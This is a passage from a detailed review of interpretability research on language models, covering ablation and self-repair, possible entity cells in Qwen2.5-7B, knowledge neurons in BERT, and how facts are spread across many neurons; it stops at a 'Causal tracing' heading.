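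The ablation also affected some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer but now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model had trained without dropout, which had been a popular explanation for such compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how much a model compensates for losing a single neuron.

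Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent repair after an ablation is just later neurons behaving as they always do. Suppose an early neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the early one adds, for a net contribution of 6. Ablating the early neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10, as if the model had repaired 40% of the damage.

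If this is right, the later unit should respond in proportion to the dose, whereas a true backup would stay off until the signal dropped below some level. Ahmad and colleagues found the one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of its true/false verdict, then changed the dose on those neurons and watched 81 later units. Of these, 68 responded reliably: 52 worked against the early neurons and 16 passed their signal on. The team fitted straight lines to the responses at three doses, and the lines predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well. The straight-line fit holds only within the normal range of activations, and the team tested it on just two tasks. Even so, a proportional response explains the results better than a mechanism that detects damage to the model.

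Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers partly reverse the output of the layer before them in five of seven model families, even when nothing has been ablated. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this can't explain every case of self-repair.

Backup units are hard to find in an intact model. For example, a later neuron might add 4 to the answer independently of the early neuron and subtract 4 in response to it. Its net effect is zero until we remove the early neuron, and then it contributes 4. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds such units by first removing the parts that seem to matter, then ranking the others by how much more damage removing each one now does than it did in the intact model. On a well-studied task in GPT-2 small, the method recovered the backup units that earlier researchers had documented.

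### What a causal claim needs

Before we say that a model uses a certain neuron for Paris, we should have at least the following:

- A selectivity score from texts that played no part in choosing the neuron, and which beats the best score from shuffled labels.
- A comparison with removing the same number of other units. Jamaa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, picked units with functional localizers, which contrast two kinds of stimulus, and found that removing the least active units sometimes did more damage.
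- A comparison with a random change of the same size, like the one that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses for a vision model.
- Evidence that the damage is specific, so that the model gets worse at Paris and not at Rome or at grammar.
- The same result with more than one replacement value, within the range that the neuron normally takes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with averages for this reason.
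- A test that inserts the signal as well as one that removes it, and a test of groups of neurons if removing one shows nothing.

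## Do language models have neurons for particular people and places?

At least one model has neurons that behave a lot like entity cells, although some may respond to a name rather than to the person or place it refers to. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues searched seven models for such neurons. They used 200 entities from PopQA, a collection of questions based on the database Wikidata. These were 48 people, 82 places, six organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series.

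The results were by far the clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP neurons. The numbers below are for that model until we get to the other six models.

### Choosing one neuron per entity

The team put each name into short fragments of the form "The [attribute] of [entity]", such as "The origin of Donald Trump" or "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons have much higher activations than others on any text, so the team also measured each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 generic prompts. They then computed a normalised activation *z* and a stability score *S*:

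$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad S=\frac{\operatorname{mean}(z)^2}{\operatorname{std}(z)}$$

The neuron with the highest *S* becomes the candidate entity cell. Suppose neuron A has *z* values of 8 and 9 on two prompts about Paris, while neuron B has 4 and 14. B has the higher mean (9 against 8.5), but A's values vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 against B's 5. A's *S* is therefore 8.5²/0.5 = 144.5, while B's is 9²/5 = 16.2.

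The score gives odd results with only two prompts per entity, the number the team used. A third neuron with *z* values of 2.00 and 2.01 barely reacts to Paris, but it scores about 804 because the two values happen to be so close. If all 530,000 neurons had independent random values from a standard bell curve, about 2,000 would score higher than neuron A.

Luck can't be the main explanation for the results, though. When the team repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, the search picked the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. If each neuron had only narrowly ranked first by chance, the extra training would usually have changed which one came out on top.

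The score also measures stability, not selectivity. One of the generic prompts is "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and the team recorded the baseline at its last token, "in". A neuron that responds to every city would score well for Paris against that baseline. But the 200 searches found 197 different neurons, so most of them can't be general detectors of names or cities.

For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were "Power", in layer 22, and "Saw", in layer 27. Yona and colleagues note that they ranked neurons from all 28 layers, so nothing forced this result, but the score favours early layers. In the first few layers, the vector at "Trump" contains little information from the surrounding text, so it is much the same after "The origin of" as after "The role of". In later layers, the vector also reflects the attribute, so even a good Trump neuron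 might vary more between prompts. The result shows where the steadiest neurons are, but equally important neurons could be in later layers.

### Making the model forget Obama

The candidate for Barack Obama was neuron 10,941 in layer 2. The team multiplied its activation by factors decreasing from 1 to −3 and measured how well the model still recalled facts about him. They used a scale on which 1 is normal recall, and took the model's performance on made-up or unfamiliar names as the baseline for knowing nothing.

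At −3, recall for Obama fell to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996 and the model continued the prompts fluently. Yona and colleagues found this effect, which they call entity-specific amnesia, for 131 of the 200 entities. It was less common for people (26 of 48) than for places (56 of 82).

None of the 16 entities whose top neuron was in layer 0 passed. Many of their names, such as "Back to the Future", "Inside Out" and "Brussels Capital Region", end in an ordinary word. The search may have just found a neuron for "future", "out" or "region", which wouldn't help much in recalling facts about the film or place.

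The amnesia result is good evidence that the neuron is specific to Obama, since such a large change to it did not affect the model's recall about Trump. It is weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron, because any negative ablation reverses the neuron's signal, and the reversed signal could itself disrupt recall.

### Inserting Obama into a question about X

The injection test goes the other way. The team replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and tried to make the model answer as if X were Obama. The test has three steps:

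1. Replace the whole vector at X with the average vector for entities at that layer.
2. Set the Obama neuron to a value based on its activation when Obama's name is present.
3. Check whether the first token of a correct answer is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

The team had 262 questions about the 131 entities that had passed the ablation test. When given the real name, the model answered only 109 of these correctly by the five-token standard, so the team used those 109 to judge the injections. The model succeeded on 63.3% with the correct neuron, but on only 1.8% with either the average vector alone or a neuron for the wrong entity. Using several neurons instead of one made little difference. Of the 79 entities with a usable question, 41 passed with a single neuron and 42 with a larger set.

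Starting from the average vector makes the neuron's task much easier. The letter X normally gives the later layers little information, but the average vector contains whatever the entities have in common, so it already resembles the name of something well known. The neuron only has to specify which one. The experiment therefore shows that a single neuron can turn a generic entity into Obama, not that it can create the whole representation of Obama from nothing. This might partly explain why Wu and colleagues got degraded text instead of the concept when they forced highly selective neurons to activate in a different setup.

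The team also tried nine injection strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200, and kept the best. If each strength succeeded as rarely as the controls did, at least one of the nine would succeed at most 16% of the time, so the choice of strength alone is unlikely to explain the 63.3% success rate, though a fixed strength would probably give a lower one. At a strength of 200, the change is 200 times the normal difference between Obama and an average entity, far outside anything the later layers received in training.

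The scoring is also generous. Suppose the question is which country Paris is in, and the injected neuron makes all French words more likely. "France" will then appear in the top five even if the model recalls nothing about Paris. The wrong-neuron control doesn't rule this out, because a Tokyo neuron would make Japanese words more likely.

### Misspellings, acronyms and other languages

An entity cell should respond to any name for its entity. The team repeated the search with different versions of three names and mostly found the same neuron for each entity. Most variants of "Barack Obama" led to neuron 10,941 in layer 2. "FBI" and the bureau's full name led to another neuron in layer 2, and "Paris" in several scripts led to one neuron in layer 1.

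The Paris result is the most convincing of the three. Names in different scripts have few or no tokens in common, so the neuron must respond to something more general than one string of letters. The misspellings are less surprising, since a misspelled name can keep some of its original tokens. Models can also recover from typos in ordinary words. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) flipped, deleted or inserted a letter in words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token. For about 40% of the misspelled words, the model's vector at the last token was closest to the correct word. This worked best around layer 15, much later than the Obama neuron in Qwen, though the two methods aren't directly comparable.

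### The same tests on other models

Ordinary instruction training hardly changed the results, and 123 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed the ablation test. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the top neurons were again in early layers, but only 42 entities met the requirements for the injection test. The Obama and Trump comparison was noisy in that model, so the team showed London and Paris instead. They chose this pair because it separated more cleanly, which is a reason not to put much weight on the example.

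The remaining four models come from other developers. In this table, an injection could use up to five neurons.

| Model | Passed the ablation test (of 200) | Also passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, 37.5% of the entities passed both tests, compared with 2.5% in Llama and Mistral. In the four other models, different versions of a name led to the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time, and the top neurons were spread over more layers. In OLMo, the ablation also damaged recall for the control entity.

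Yona and colleagues suggest the difference might come from the training data. It could also come from the method, because a search for single neurons would work badly on a model that uses five or ten neurons for Obama. Either way, these results are not enough to conclude that language models have entity cells.

Another limit is that all 200 entities are popular, and the team found better coverage for the more popular ones. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, while English Wikipedia has about seven million articles. If the model recognises far more entities than it has early neurons, most of them can't have their own neuron.

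### How early layers put a name together

Entity cells appear in the part of the model that combines tokens into names. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything like "north" or "east". Researchers call recombining such pieces detokenization. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), the term comes from a 2022 study that found neurons for "Libertarian", which the tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) notes that the same study also found neurons in early layers that fire on the names of famous people.

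In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how Llama 2 7B combines tokens into words. They split words that are normally a single token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or", and "error" became "err" and "or". Because the second token is the same in both words, only attention can supply the information that distinguishes them at that position. When they copied the output of attention in layer 1 at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the model's final representation moved towards "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the two words.

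They also tried pairs with the same first token, such as "folder" and "food". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward part closed 53%. So attention carries the earlier token forward, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last token. Attention and feed-forward layers had the same roles in all twelve models they tested. In models that use rotary position encoding, a common way of tracking word order, the process took one to five layers, which fits the location of the entity cells well.

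After this, the last token represents the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last token of a multi-token word and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2 7B, the model reproduced all the tokens 64% of the time, but for about 23% of the words it failed with vectors from every layer. Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify nearby tokens from a vector. At the last token of a name like "Star Wars", both "Star" and "Wars" quickly became hard to identify, apparently because the model had overwritten them with a representation of the films.

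None of this requires a separate neuron for each name. Busigin and Pinter scaled the feed-forward output up and down and found that the quality of the combined word changed smoothly, which they take as evidence against a simple lookup. This result doesn't rule out entity cells, because scaling a layer's output also scales each neuron's contribution, so a single "poor" neuron could also give a smooth curve. They also studied only artificially split words, not real names that span several tokens.

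Research on another model provides more direct evidence against entity cells. A team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, retrieves facts about athletes. A neuron can easily detect a two-part name. For example, if one input is 1 for "Michael" and another is 1 for "Jordan", a neuron that adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0 is active only for "Michael Jordan". The team asked whether such neurons could each combine the tokens of a name and output all the facts the model stores about the person.

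If the model has neurons for Jordan, the same neurons should matter for every fact about him. The team found nine facts that the model knew about him and ablated the neurons in layers 2 to 6 one at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The only exception was a moderate correlation between the effects on two dates, the years of his NBA draft and of an Olympics.

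The DeepMind team's finding contradicts the idea that Pythia has an entity cell for Michael Jordan, at least in the layers they studied. It doesn't contradict the Qwen results, because the pattern varies a lot between models. The team also left out layers 0 and 1, where Qwen has many of its entity cells.

Models can also handle names that training can't have given a dedicated neuron. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, recovered entities' full names from a model's internal vectors, even for entities it hadn't seen in training. An entity cell may therefore be a shortcut for famous names that supplements a more general process.

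### A neuron for Japan, or for the word "Japan"?

Three pairs of entities in Qwen2.5-7B share a top neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The entities in each pair are related, so these shared neurons look a bit like the concept cell that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow.

But each pair also ends in the same word, and the search used activations at the last token. The template adds to the overlap by putting "of" before "Japan" in "The origin of Japan", just as in "Empire of Japan". An early layer whose activations depend mostly on the last couple of words would not distinguish the two well.

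Other pairs on the list support this explanation. Jesus and "Jesus in Islam" are closely related but end in different words, and they have different neurons. The same is true of New York and New York City. Mexico and New Mexico also have different neurons even though they end in the same word, so the last token isn't the only factor. Adding "New" before "Mexico" seems to be enough to change the neuron, while adding "Empire of" before "Japan" isn't.

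Reversing the neuron shared by Troy and Helen of Troy specifically damages recall about Troy, but Helen fails the same test. The simplest explanation is that the neuron is for Troy and responds to Helen's name only because it contains "Troy". This explanation doesn't work for the human cell that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow, because their names have no part in common. Qwen's neurons may still have such associations, since the list gives only the top neuron for each entity. The Obama neuron, for example, might also respond weakly to Joe Biden.

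Ambiguous names raise the same problem. The list includes Georgia, which could be the country or the US state, and "The location of Georgia" doesn't show which is meant. The neuron for Georgia is in layer 1. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues studied how five models separate such cases when the text makes the meaning clear, in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025). In Llama 2 7B, mentions of the two Georgias were mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separate by layer 8. Across the models, mentions of the same entity clustered best about a fifth of the way through the layers.

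If Qwen2.5-7B works like the other models, it identifies which entity the text is about roughly a fifth of the way through, at layer 5 or 6, and most of its entity cells fire before then. A neuron in layer 1 could therefore respond to "Georgia" in any sense. Similarly, the neurons for titles like *Cars*, *Up* and *Seven* could be responding to the ordinary words. These neurons all passed the ablation test, but reversing a neuron for the word "seven" would also make it hard for the model to answer questions about the film *Seven*.

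The Paris neuron responds to the name in several scripts, so it isn't tied to one spelling. Such neurons are probably best described as responding to a familiar name and its variants. They usually respond to only one entity because most famous names refer to only one. To test this, we could measure the Georgia neuron's response to texts about the country and texts about the US state, or check whether the Obama neuron responds to "Michelle Obama".

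### Recognising Obama and knowing about him

Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as access points to facts and don't claim that the cells store the facts. The Obama neuron always adds the same vector at his name, scaled by its activation, whether the question is about his wife or birthplace. The rest of the model still has to combine that vector with "spouse" to get "Michelle" and with "born in" to get "Hawaii".

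The vector might be an arbitrary label that the weights of later layers connect to Michelle and Hawaii. Or it might already contain some of the facts, for instance with one part that later layers read as "American" and another that they read as "politician". In both cases, the injection test would succeed and reversing the neuron would cause amnesia, so neither experiment shows where the facts are.

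A better test would be to set the Obama neuron to zero and ask for the wife of the 44th US president, without using his name. If the model still outputs "Michelle", that neuron can't be the only place the model stores the fact.

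## Are facts stored in a few neurons?

The Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B helps the model recall facts about Obama, but the facts could be stored elsewhere. Feed-forward layers are an obvious place to look because they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. The simplest hypothesis is that each fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, is stored in its own handful of neurons, which we could find and switch off.

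A few neurons can measurably affect whether a model gives the right answer, but there is much less evidence that those neurons store the fact.

### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared the feed-forward layer to a memory of key-value pairs. Such a memory checks a query against every key and returns a sum of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. In the formula for the feed-forward layer, the query is the residual stream *x*, neuron *i*'s key is its input vector *kᵢ*, its value is its output vector *vᵢ*, and the weight is its activation.

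The algebra also holds for a transformer with random weights, so it can't show that a trained model stores anything this way. Geva and colleagues therefore examined what the keys detect and what the values contribute in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) examined 160 of the 65,536 feed-forward neurons in a 16-layer language model, ten from each layer. Graduate students read the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns were about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more were about meaning, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

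These patterns are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study didn't compare neurons with random directions. Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns for random directions in BERT about as often as for neurons. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also makes it unlikely that each neuron stores just one fact.

To interpret a value, the team multiplied it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token. The highest-scoring token is the one the neuron favours most. They checked whether that token was the next word in the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was, but in the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, compared with about 0.0004% for a random guess. One neuron in layer 15 favoured "part", which was the next word in 92% of its top 50 examples, including "owing in large part". That neuron has stored a common English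 phrase rather than a fact such as one about Ireland.

Most of the model's predictions came from combinations of neurons. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, no single neuron in the layer ranked highest the token that the whole layer ranked highest.

For example, suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and 2 to "France", while another adds 3 to "Rome" and 2 to "France". "France" is not the top token for either neuron, but its total is 4, while each city's is 3. When a single neuron's top token did match its layer's, it was a very common word like "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns and that other predictions need several neurons.

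The comparison with a memory is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the retrieval of knowledge as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break a model's activations into more readable parts.)

### How to find a knowledge neuron

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) built on this idea by looking for the neurons that store individual facts. They wrote each fact as a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and gave BERT-base a sentence with the tail missing: "The capital of Ireland is __". BERT-base was trained to fill in blanks and has 12 layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons. The team looked only at activations at the blank.

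They scored each neuron with a method called integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=\bar a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *āᵢ* is the neuron's normal activation, and *P*(*c*) is the probability of the right answer when we set the activation to *c*. The derivative measures how much that probability changes for a tiny change in the activation. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the changes. The team approximated the integral with 20 steps.

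Suppose the probability of "Dublin" is 40% when a neuron's activation is 0, rises to 60% as the activation increases to 3, and stays there up to the normal activation of 4. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 4 gives the neuron's correct contribution of 20 percentage points. Using only the gradient at 4 would give a contribution of zero, because the probability is no longer changing there.

The integral for one neuron equals the probability at its normal activation minus the probability at zero, which is the effect of zero-ablating the neuron. Computing the formula as written therefore saves no work over ablating the neuron directly. Raising all the neurons in a layer together does save work, because it gives all their gradients at once. Dai and colleagues presumably used this shortcut, since they needed only 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, far too little time to treat 36,864 neurons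 separately. With the shortcut, a neuron's score only approximates the effect of ablating it alone.

The full search has four steps:

1. Write several prompts that express the same fact in different words. The data set had 8.63 wordings per relation on average.
2. Score the neurons on each prompt and keep those that score above 0.2 times the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that pass on a large share of the prompts, starting at 70%.
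4. Raise or lower that share by five percentage points at a time until the facts of each relation have between two and five neurons on average.

The third step is meant to remove neurons that respond to a particular wording. A neuron that reacts to the phrase "the capital of" should be excluded when the question is worded differently in another prompt, and a neuron for the fact should remain.

The search found 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. The fourth step guarantees an average between two and five, so this number doesn't show how compactly BERT stores facts. A target of 40 to 50 neurons would have produced a much larger average from the same model.

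### What the neurons do

Dai and colleagues tested whether these few neurons affect the answer. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so zeroing the neurons would reduce a probability of 50% to about 35%. When the team instead chose neurons by activation alone, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%.

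The comparison shows that attribution is far better than activation for finding neurons that affect the prediction. But some of the 29% drop is expected, because the search picks neurons whose removal should lower the probability. Most of the probability also remains, so the model has not lost the fact.

A more independent test used new text. The team collected web sentences that contained both the head and the tail of a fact, then hid the tail. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 at the hidden word. The average was 0.019 in sentences chosen only because they contained the head, with a random word hidden, and −0.018 in random sentences.

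However, the hidden word also differed between the groups. For the Irish fact, it was always "Dublin" in the first group and could be almost anything in the second. A neuron that helps the model output "Dublin", or the name of any city, would produce the same result even if it didn't store the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital.

Results from individual sentences partly address this objection. The neurons for the Irish fact had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence that described Dublin as "the capital and largest city of Ireland", and 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination. "Dublin" was the hidden word in both, so the neurons respond to more than the answer, but they might just be responding to the word "capital".

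### One fact or a whole relation?

A neuron that responds to "capital" should help the model recall the capitals of both France and Japan. Researchers call a neuron relation-specific if it responds to a relation in general, and they have looked for such neurons in Llama 2 models. The overlaps that Dai and colleagues measured give some idea of how common these neurons might be in BERT.

Two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, while two facts with the same relation shared 1.23. So about 30% of a fact's neurons also belong to another randomly chosen fact with the same relation. The data set had 27,738 facts and 34 relations, or about 816 facts per relation. If the sharing is even, a typical "Dublin" neuron is also a knowledge neuron for roughly 240 other facts with the same relation, such as other capitals.

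The sharing may also be very uneven. An average of 1.23 could come from one neuron shared by every fact in the relation, another shared by about half of them, and two or three used by only a single fact. We can't tell from the average alone whether the sharing is this uneven.

BERT-base also has too few neurons for every fact to have its own. At 4.13 neurons each, the 27,738 facts in just one data set would need about 115,000 neurons if none were shared, which is three times as many as the model has.

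### Neurons for singular and plural

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to a rule of grammar rather than a fact about the world. English speakers say "this horse" but "these horses", and BERT usually gets this right. The team took 1,000 sentence pairs that differ only in such a word, treated the correct word as the answer, and looked for the neurons that contributed to it.

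They found one neuron for plural and one for singular. The plural neuron, in layer 9, was identified for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". The singular neuron, in layer 10, was identified for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Neither was identified for the opposite grammatical number. By the standards of the original study, BERT stores singular and plural in one neuron each.

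Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words and raised that of most singular ones. The effect extended to words that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "two", "both" and "several". But zeroing the neuron changed which word BERT preferred in at most 5.2% of cases.

The plural neuron also affected words that don't require a plural noun. Setting it to zero made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, but "scattered rioting" is also grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store "token expression patterns", meaning which tokens tend to appear together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge of grammar or facts.

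Defenders of knowledge neurons can reasonably reply that changing the model's choice is a demanding test. If BERT gives "these" a probability of 80% and "this" 1%, an ablation that halves the first and doubles the second has a large effect, but BERT still prefers "these" by 40% to 2%. Removing one neuron may also change little if other neurons represent the plural too, as in the earlier example of two redundant Paris neurons. The 5.2% figure therefore shows that BERT rarely needs this neuron, but leaves open whether the information is in other neurons.

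The finding about "scattered" isn't decisive either. The word usually describes several things, so a neuron that represents "more than one" could well make it more likely.

Grammar neurons in the same layers also aren't evidence against a memory for facts, since a memory could hold both. But they do undermine the case for the search's name, because the search finds any neuron that consistently makes a particular output more likely. Finding a neuron this way is therefore no evidence that it stores a fact.

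Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. A neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely after several wordings of a question about Ireland's capital acts partly like a memory. But if a model knows that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, we would also expect it to know which country Dublin is the capital of. Niu and colleagues tested this kind of consistency by editing models, and the edits often failed to carry over to related questions.

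### Different wording, different neurons

The search for knowledge neurons assumes that different wordings of a question lead to mostly the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each fact, they located the neurons for each wording separately, then calculated what share of those neurons appeared for more than one wording.

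If three wordings lead to ten different neurons in total, and two of those neurons appear for at least two wordings, the score is 0.2. The measure is lenient because a neuron doesn't have to appear for every wording. Chen and colleagues counted a fact as inconsistent if its score was below a fixed threshold, and used three methods to find the neurons. All three methods classified 42% of the facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3.

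Those percentages depend on the threshold, but the average scores are low both above and below it. In Llama 3, inconsistent facts averaged about 0.03, so nearly every neuron was identified for only one wording of a fact. Even the "consistent" facts averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

The team then set the weights of the located neurons to zero. In Llama 3, the erasure success score for inconsistent facts was 0.34 on the wording the team had used to find the neurons, but only 0.04 on other wordings. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30, respectively. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the inconsistent facts' score on other wordings to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

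Chen and colleagues conclude that for many facts, the neurons involved depend on the query. They also argue that attention selects the neurons for each query, because weakening the strongest attention connections lowered those neurons' activations but barely affected other neurons. This second claim is less convincing because attention carries information from the question to the position where the model answers. Weakening it would therefore affect any neuron that responds to the question, whether or not the model was selecting from a store of facts.

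Some of the differences between wordings could also come from how the neurons are measured. Suppose two neurons contribute almost equally to "Dublin", and a small change in wording pushes the first just above the cutoff and the second just below it. The search would then return different neurons even though the model uses the same two for both wordings. The erasure results are more informative because they don't depend only on which neurons the search returns.

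Redundancy is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, separate neurons that encode the same fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found similar redundancy among layers. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before the model can produce a particular fact about it. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the same fact had several such sets, any one of which was enough. The sets often skipped layers.

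A list of located neurons can still help show when a model is recalling a fact, since this only requires the neurons to be active during recall. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses knowledge neurons to study questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the company that makes a certain car.

### Answers as sums of partial evidence

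A model can also get a fact right without any one part having the whole answer. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) gives an example from arithmetic. To decide whether a number is divisible by 6, a network could add 1 point if the number is even, add 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, which neither test can identify alone.

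The team found a similar process in Pythia 2.8B when the model completed sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each part of the model directly added to the scores of different answers, using essentially the same multiplication that Geva's team had used on single neurons. Each attention layer consists of several heads, and the team also separated what each head took from the subject ("The Colosseum") from what it took from the relation ("is in the country of").

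There were four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read the subject and favour things connected with it, whatever the question. One still favoured "basketball" when the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country.
- Relation heads read the relation and favour many possible answers, such as Italy, Spain and other countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt favour many answers of the right kind, without particularly favouring the correct one.

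Suppose the subject heads add 3 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the other parts add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". The totals are 5 for Italy, 3 for Rome and 2 for Spain, so the model answers correctly. Without the points from the other parts, Italy and Rome would tie, so those points are important for the answer even though they contain no information about the Colosseum.

This gives another interpretation of Dai's results. The team looked for neurons at the blank, where the model produces its answer. If BERT works like Pythia, some of those neurons would just favour cities when the question asks for a capital. Removing them would lower the probability of "Dublin", and facts with the same relation would share them. They can't all do this, because facts with the same relation would then share nearly all their neurons, and they don't.

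The subject heads get the connection between the Colosseum and Italy from the vector at the subject's last token. According to earlier research that Chughtai and colleagues build on, early feed-forward layers add such facts to that vector before the model processes the question. Dai's search would have missed those neurons because it covered only the blank.

Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the ten most likely tokens. They found similar mechanisms in other models, though in larger ones the relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject.

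Google DeepMind's team, which studied the same model's facts about athletes, looked more closely at the early layers. One possibility was direct lookup, in which each important neuron maps the tokens of a name straight to facts without using other neurons' outputs. To test this, the team blocked each early feed-forward layer's effect on later ones but kept its direct contribution to the answer. Performance dropped significantly, which suggests that some neurons build on intermediate results. The team considered this only weak evidence against direct lookup, since a model could do some of both.

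The process that Chughtai and colleagues describe also runs in one direction, which may help explain the "reversal curse", in which models that learn "A is B" in training often can't name A when given B. A key that detects A and a value that produces B connect A to B, and strengthening that connection doesn't help the model get from B to A. This explanation fits the comparison with a key-value memory well, but the evidence for it is indirect.

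### Many neurons, but related ones

A fact could involve many neurons and still be easy to understand, if each neuron had a sensible role. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong typically takes changes to many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

For example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

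This neuron can't be where the model stores either particular fact. It contributes a name that belongs in both answers, and the rest of the model has to determine that the name is appropriate. In that respect it looks a lot like one of Niu's token patterns. Removing the neuron to make the model forget the program might also make the model worse at naming the evangelist.

"Related" is also a fairly loose standard. A neuron for the Gospels is just as related to who wrote the first Gospel as to who wrote the fourth. We can use a set of such neurons to identify which topics the model draws on for its answer, but to explain how it gets from those topics to "John", we would also need to know how the neurons connect.

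These results don't conflict with the amnesia that Yona and colleagues caused by reversing one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. A model could depend heavily on one neuron in an early layer to recognise a name and still use many neurons to recall each fact about the person.

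## Does changing a located unit change what the model knows?

If a model stores a fact in one place, changing the weights there should change the model's answers about that fact. Researchers often test this by editing a model so that it gives a false answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. These edits usually change the answer to the targeted question. But edits to layers that don't seem to hold the fact can also change it, and the edits often leave answers to closely related questions unchanged.

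### Causal tracing

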